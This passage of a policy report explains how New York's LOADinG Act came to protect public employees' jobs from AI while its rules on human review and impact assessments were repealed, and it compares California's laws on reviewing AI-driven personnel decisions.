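The bank cut other jobs after the dispute. By September 2026 it had cut more than 1,000 that year by the union's count, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), although the bank said more than 500 of those affected had moved to other roles. The union had also accused the bank of advertising similar technology jobs in India, which the bank denied. The two sides were negotiating a new workplace agreement, and the union wanted it to include a better redundancy process. A clause requiring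 the bank to share the workload figures behind any proposed cut would have exposed the 2025 mistake without a tribunal case.

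## New York's ban on displacing public employees with AI

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) bars nearly every public employer in the state from displacing staff with AI or giving AI duties that staff now perform. The first version also required trained people to review automated decisions. The legislature repealed that requirement before it took effect, partly restored it, then repealed it again. The act now protects public employees' jobs without requiring them to review automated decisions.

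### Four acts in fourteen months

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first act on 21 December 2024. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9430-B* (2024) required "meaningful human review" whenever a state agency used automated decision-making for public benefits, or for anything else that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. Agencies also had to carry out impact assessments at least every two years, including tests for accuracy and bias. If an assessment showed discriminatory results, the agency had to stop using the system.

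The same act banned agencies from using automation to displace employees, which included cutting their pay or regular hours. It also banned them from transferring to software any duties that employees already performed or would ordinarily perform in the future. The sponsor added these job protections three days before both houses passed the bill, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, the fullest history of the law. The institute, a conservative think tank, opposes the act, so its account needs checking against the statutes.

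New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislators on how to revise it. Hochul signed the first revision on 14 February 2025, less than eight weeks after signing the original, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The New York State Senate's *S. 822* (2025) repealed the review and assessment rules and dropped the ban on transferring future duties. It moved the other two bans into the civil service law, and they took effect that July.

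Legislators then restored the assessments, by 59 votes to 0 in the Senate and 143 to 2 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 7599-C* (2025) applied them to every level of government, but only from December 2026. In February 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) repealed them again.

| | December 2024 | February 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
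|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on displacing employees | Enacted for state agencies | Kept | Extended to schools and public universities | Extended to local government |
| Ban on transferring existing duties | Enacted for state agencies | Kept | Extended to schools and public universities | Extended to local government |
| Ban on transferring future duties | Enacted | Repealed | Not restored | Not restored |
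| Meaningful human review | Required after a year | Repealed | Partly restored, after a year | Repealed |
| Impact assessments | Required after a year | Repealed | Restored, after a year | Repealed |

The statutes confirm the Manhattan Institute's main finding, that the review and assessment rules never bound any agency. The institute also describes the job protections as growing with each of the last two acts. They did cover more employers each time, but the range of software they cover has narrowed. The first act applied to programs that follow predefined rules, and the December 2025 act extended the bans to such software. The February 2026 act removed that software from the bans, and the current definition of an AI system leaves out "basic automation" and systems in which fixed rules trigger fixed actions. Michigan's fraud software, which turned an unanswered questionnaire into a fraud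 finding, would probably fall outside that definition.

The bans for state and local government and for school districts expire on 1 July 2028. The date is less certain for the public universities, because the February 2026 act added their protections as new provisions and its closing section doesn't clearly apply the expiry to them.

The legislative record doesn't show why the job protections survived and the review rules didn't. The sponsor's memo for the first revision described some of the original rules as unnecessarily burdensome, according to the Manhattan Institute. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, blames Hochul for weakening the act's transparency provisions. The state's main teachers' union supported the bill that restored the assessments, so the outcome doesn't show that unions gave up review in exchange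 for job protections.

### A clerk who keeps the job but need not check

Suppose a county clerk decides who receives a rent grant that the county funds itself. The county buys an AI system that reads each application and recommends a decision. Under the act, the county can't dismiss the clerk because of the system, cut the clerk's regular hours or hand the decisions over to the software. But the act doesn't require that the clerk open the application, learn how the system goes wrong or have authority to reject its recommendation. If the county later creates a new kind of grant that no employee has ever handled, it may be able to use AI alone, because the act no longer bans transferring future duties.

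A union could argue that a clerk who accepts every recommendation has already lost the duty to the software. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the act doesn't define "displacement" or say what counts as transferring a duty, and the Manhattan Institute found no court or agency that had interpreted either term.

The table below counts errors in 10,000 applications, and the clerk's job is equally secure in every row. In this hypothetical example, the clerk gets 8% of applications wrong when working alone. When reviewing the software's decisions, the clerk performs like the pharmacist described earlier, catching 60% of the software's errors and wrongly changing 2% of its correct decisions.

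| How the clerk works | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without the software | 800 | 800 |
| Accepts every recommendation | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reviews each recommendation | 580 | 238 |

With the weaker software, applicants are best off if the clerk reviews its recommendations and worst off if the clerk accepts them all. With the better software, applicants face 700 more errors if the ban discourages the county from buying it than if the clerk accepts every recommendation. Protecting the clerk's job doesn't determine whether the county buys the software or whether the clerk reviews its recommendations. The repealed assessments would at least have tested how accurate the software was. Without that test, the county may not know whether the software is the weaker or the better kind.

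A law can protect jobs without requiring human oversight, but even this law's supporters have confused the two. In a June 2025 memo, New York State United Teachers (2025) told legislators that the February amendment required continued human review, when it had repealed that requirement. A year later, four months after the second repeal, the general counsel of the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a public employees' union, wrote in CSEA's *Advocate* (2026) that the law "requires meaningful human review". CSEA's leaflet for members, *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence*, is accurate and lists only job protections and disclosure rules. If a union's general counsel can believe in a safeguard that no longer exists, so could a county manager deciding whether to trust a new system. This is the false sense of security that Green warns about, but it has even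 less basis here, because the reviewers Green described were at least required.

### What the comptroller found

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published an audit of AI oversight in April 2025. It covered January 2019 to November 2024, the period just before the act, so it can't show the act's effects. The auditors examined the agencies responsible for prisons, motor vehicles, transport and older people. None formally required human oversight or regularly checked that its AI was accurate and unbiased, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The prison agency used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls, and its vendor contract did nothing to reduce the chance that bias would lead to an unfair investigation.

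The state had a separate AI policy that called for human oversight, but the Manhattan Institute reports that the auditors found no process for monitoring whether agencies complied. Restoring the review requirement to the act would therefore achieve little without enforcement, as Michigan's two-year breach of a federal rule showed.

The auditors also found that the state had no inventory of its AI systems. The state published one on 30 December 2025, and only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI that could directly affect the public. Zou found that it omitted systems including facial recognition that the motor vehicle department has used since 2010 and chatbots at at least seven county social services departments. A policy update in June 2026 left agencies to assess the risks of their AI largely on their own.

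New York City has made some progress since a separate state audit in 2023. But the comptroller's follow-up audit found that the city still had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, Smart Cities Dive reported.

### Disputes, delays and the case on each side

The Manhattan Institute searched court decisions and rulings by the state's Public Employment Relations Board, which hears public-sector labour disputes, and found no formal dispute under the act. Disputes may still exist, because complaints to the board usually stay private until it decides them, which often takes a year or more.

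The nearest case is from Nassau County, on Long Island, where CSEA complained to the board in September 2025 that the district attorney's office had reduced employees' overtime by giving case-entry work to automated systems without negotiating. The complaint relied on bargaining law because the act didn't yet cover counties. Even now, lost overtime wouldn't count as displacement, since the act protects only regular hours. The ban on transferring existing duties might apply if the software counted as AI. The published accounts don't compare the accuracy of the automated entries with that of the employees' entries.

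Critics expect the act to make services slower and more expensive. The Empire Center, a think tank in Albany, points out that technology had been shrinking the state's clerical workforce for decades, from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023. In its best example, three authorities replaced about 2,000 toll collectors with automatic tolling, which it says improved safety, air quality and travel times. As this example shows, keeping people in their jobs can have drawbacks for the public. But collecting a toll is simpler than deciding a benefit claim, and in Indiana the loss of dedicated caseworkers contributed to poor and disabled people losing benefits.

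The Manhattan Institute objects most to the ban on transferring duties, because it applies even when nobody loses a job or any pay. An agency that waited for a clerk to retire might still be unable to give the clerk's work to AI. Since the act doesn't define these terms, the institute expects agencies' lawyers to read them broadly and confine AI to minor tasks. It cites research in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by 14% on average. Those agents kept working alongside the AI, though, which the act doesn't clearly forbid. Zou found county chatbots handling extra calls about public benefits, so the ban hasn't kept AI out of county offices altogether.

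New York State United Teachers, which supports the ban, wants people to make any important decision that could have "life altering consequences" for the public. The unions also say openly that they want to protect their members' jobs. Wayne Spence, the president of the Public Employees Federation, told a conference that "AI must not come at the price of union jobs" (PEF, 2026). The Empire Center takes such remarks as proof that the unions' concerns about safety were a pretext. Even if it is right, the unions' motive doesn't determine whether the law reduces errors.

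Nobody appears to have published error rates, waiting times or costs for New York agencies from before and after the bans. By early December 2026, the bans had applied to state agencies for about 17 months and to counties for less than a year. That is a short time to judge a law whose main effect may be to deter agencies from buying some software.

### California put the two protections in separate laws

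California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, requires a person to corroborate firing and discipline decisions that rest primarily on AI, but it doesn't protect jobs from automation. New York's act requires much less of public employers that use software for such decisions. They must publish a list of the tools, and employers other than state agencies must do so only "to the extent feasible".

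California's SB 947 has reviewers check records beyond the software's output, which worked well in Allegheny County, where screeners caught wrong scores by consulting records the fault hadn't affected. But those screeners were deciding whether to investigate, while a reviewer under SB 947 has to find support for a decision the software has already suggested, and a long personnel file will often contain something that fits. The word "primarily" also lets employers avoid the rule, since a manager can say the AI output was only one of several factors.

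California's two education staffing laws from the same year, one for state university faculty and one for public schools, are closer to New York's approach. Both aim to keep people teaching, so how well someone reviews AI output matters only if teachers use AI, for example to mark essays. As reported, neither law requires teachers to read essays that software has marked.

The California schools law also allows outsourcing, as long as the contractor is a person. New York's act has a similar gap, since it restricts transferring work to AI but not to other people. The faculty union at the City University of New York, PSC-CUNY, addressed this in its contract, which it says requires the person who teaches each course, online or not, to hold an instructional staff position at the university.

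### What data would settle it

For New York, researchers would need each county's error rates and waiting times for the same benefit before and after the bans reached local government. Because the bans reached every county at once, researchers would have to compare New York's counties with similar ones in neighbouring states. Appeals reveal little about wrongful approvals, so outside examiners would have to recheck a random sample of decisions. Researchers would also need a full list of the offices that use AI, and the state's inventory is far from complete.

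Such a comparison would measure the effect of protecting jobs. To measure what a review requirement adds, the state could randomly choose half of the offices that use the same software and have their clerks record their own decisions before seeing the software's recommendation. Clerks in both groups would have the same job protection, so any difference in errors would come from how they reviewed. The state could run this experiment before the legislature has to decide whether to renew the bans in 2028.

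Testing SB 947 would require employers to keep each AI recommendation to fire or discipline someone, along with the reviewer's decision and the evidence behind that decision. Experienced arbitrators could then judge a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendations. Their verdicts would help estimate how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations and how often they override correct ones. To test the education laws, independent teachers could re-mark a sample of student work, and researchers could compare what students learn in protected and unprotected institutions that use the same AI tools.
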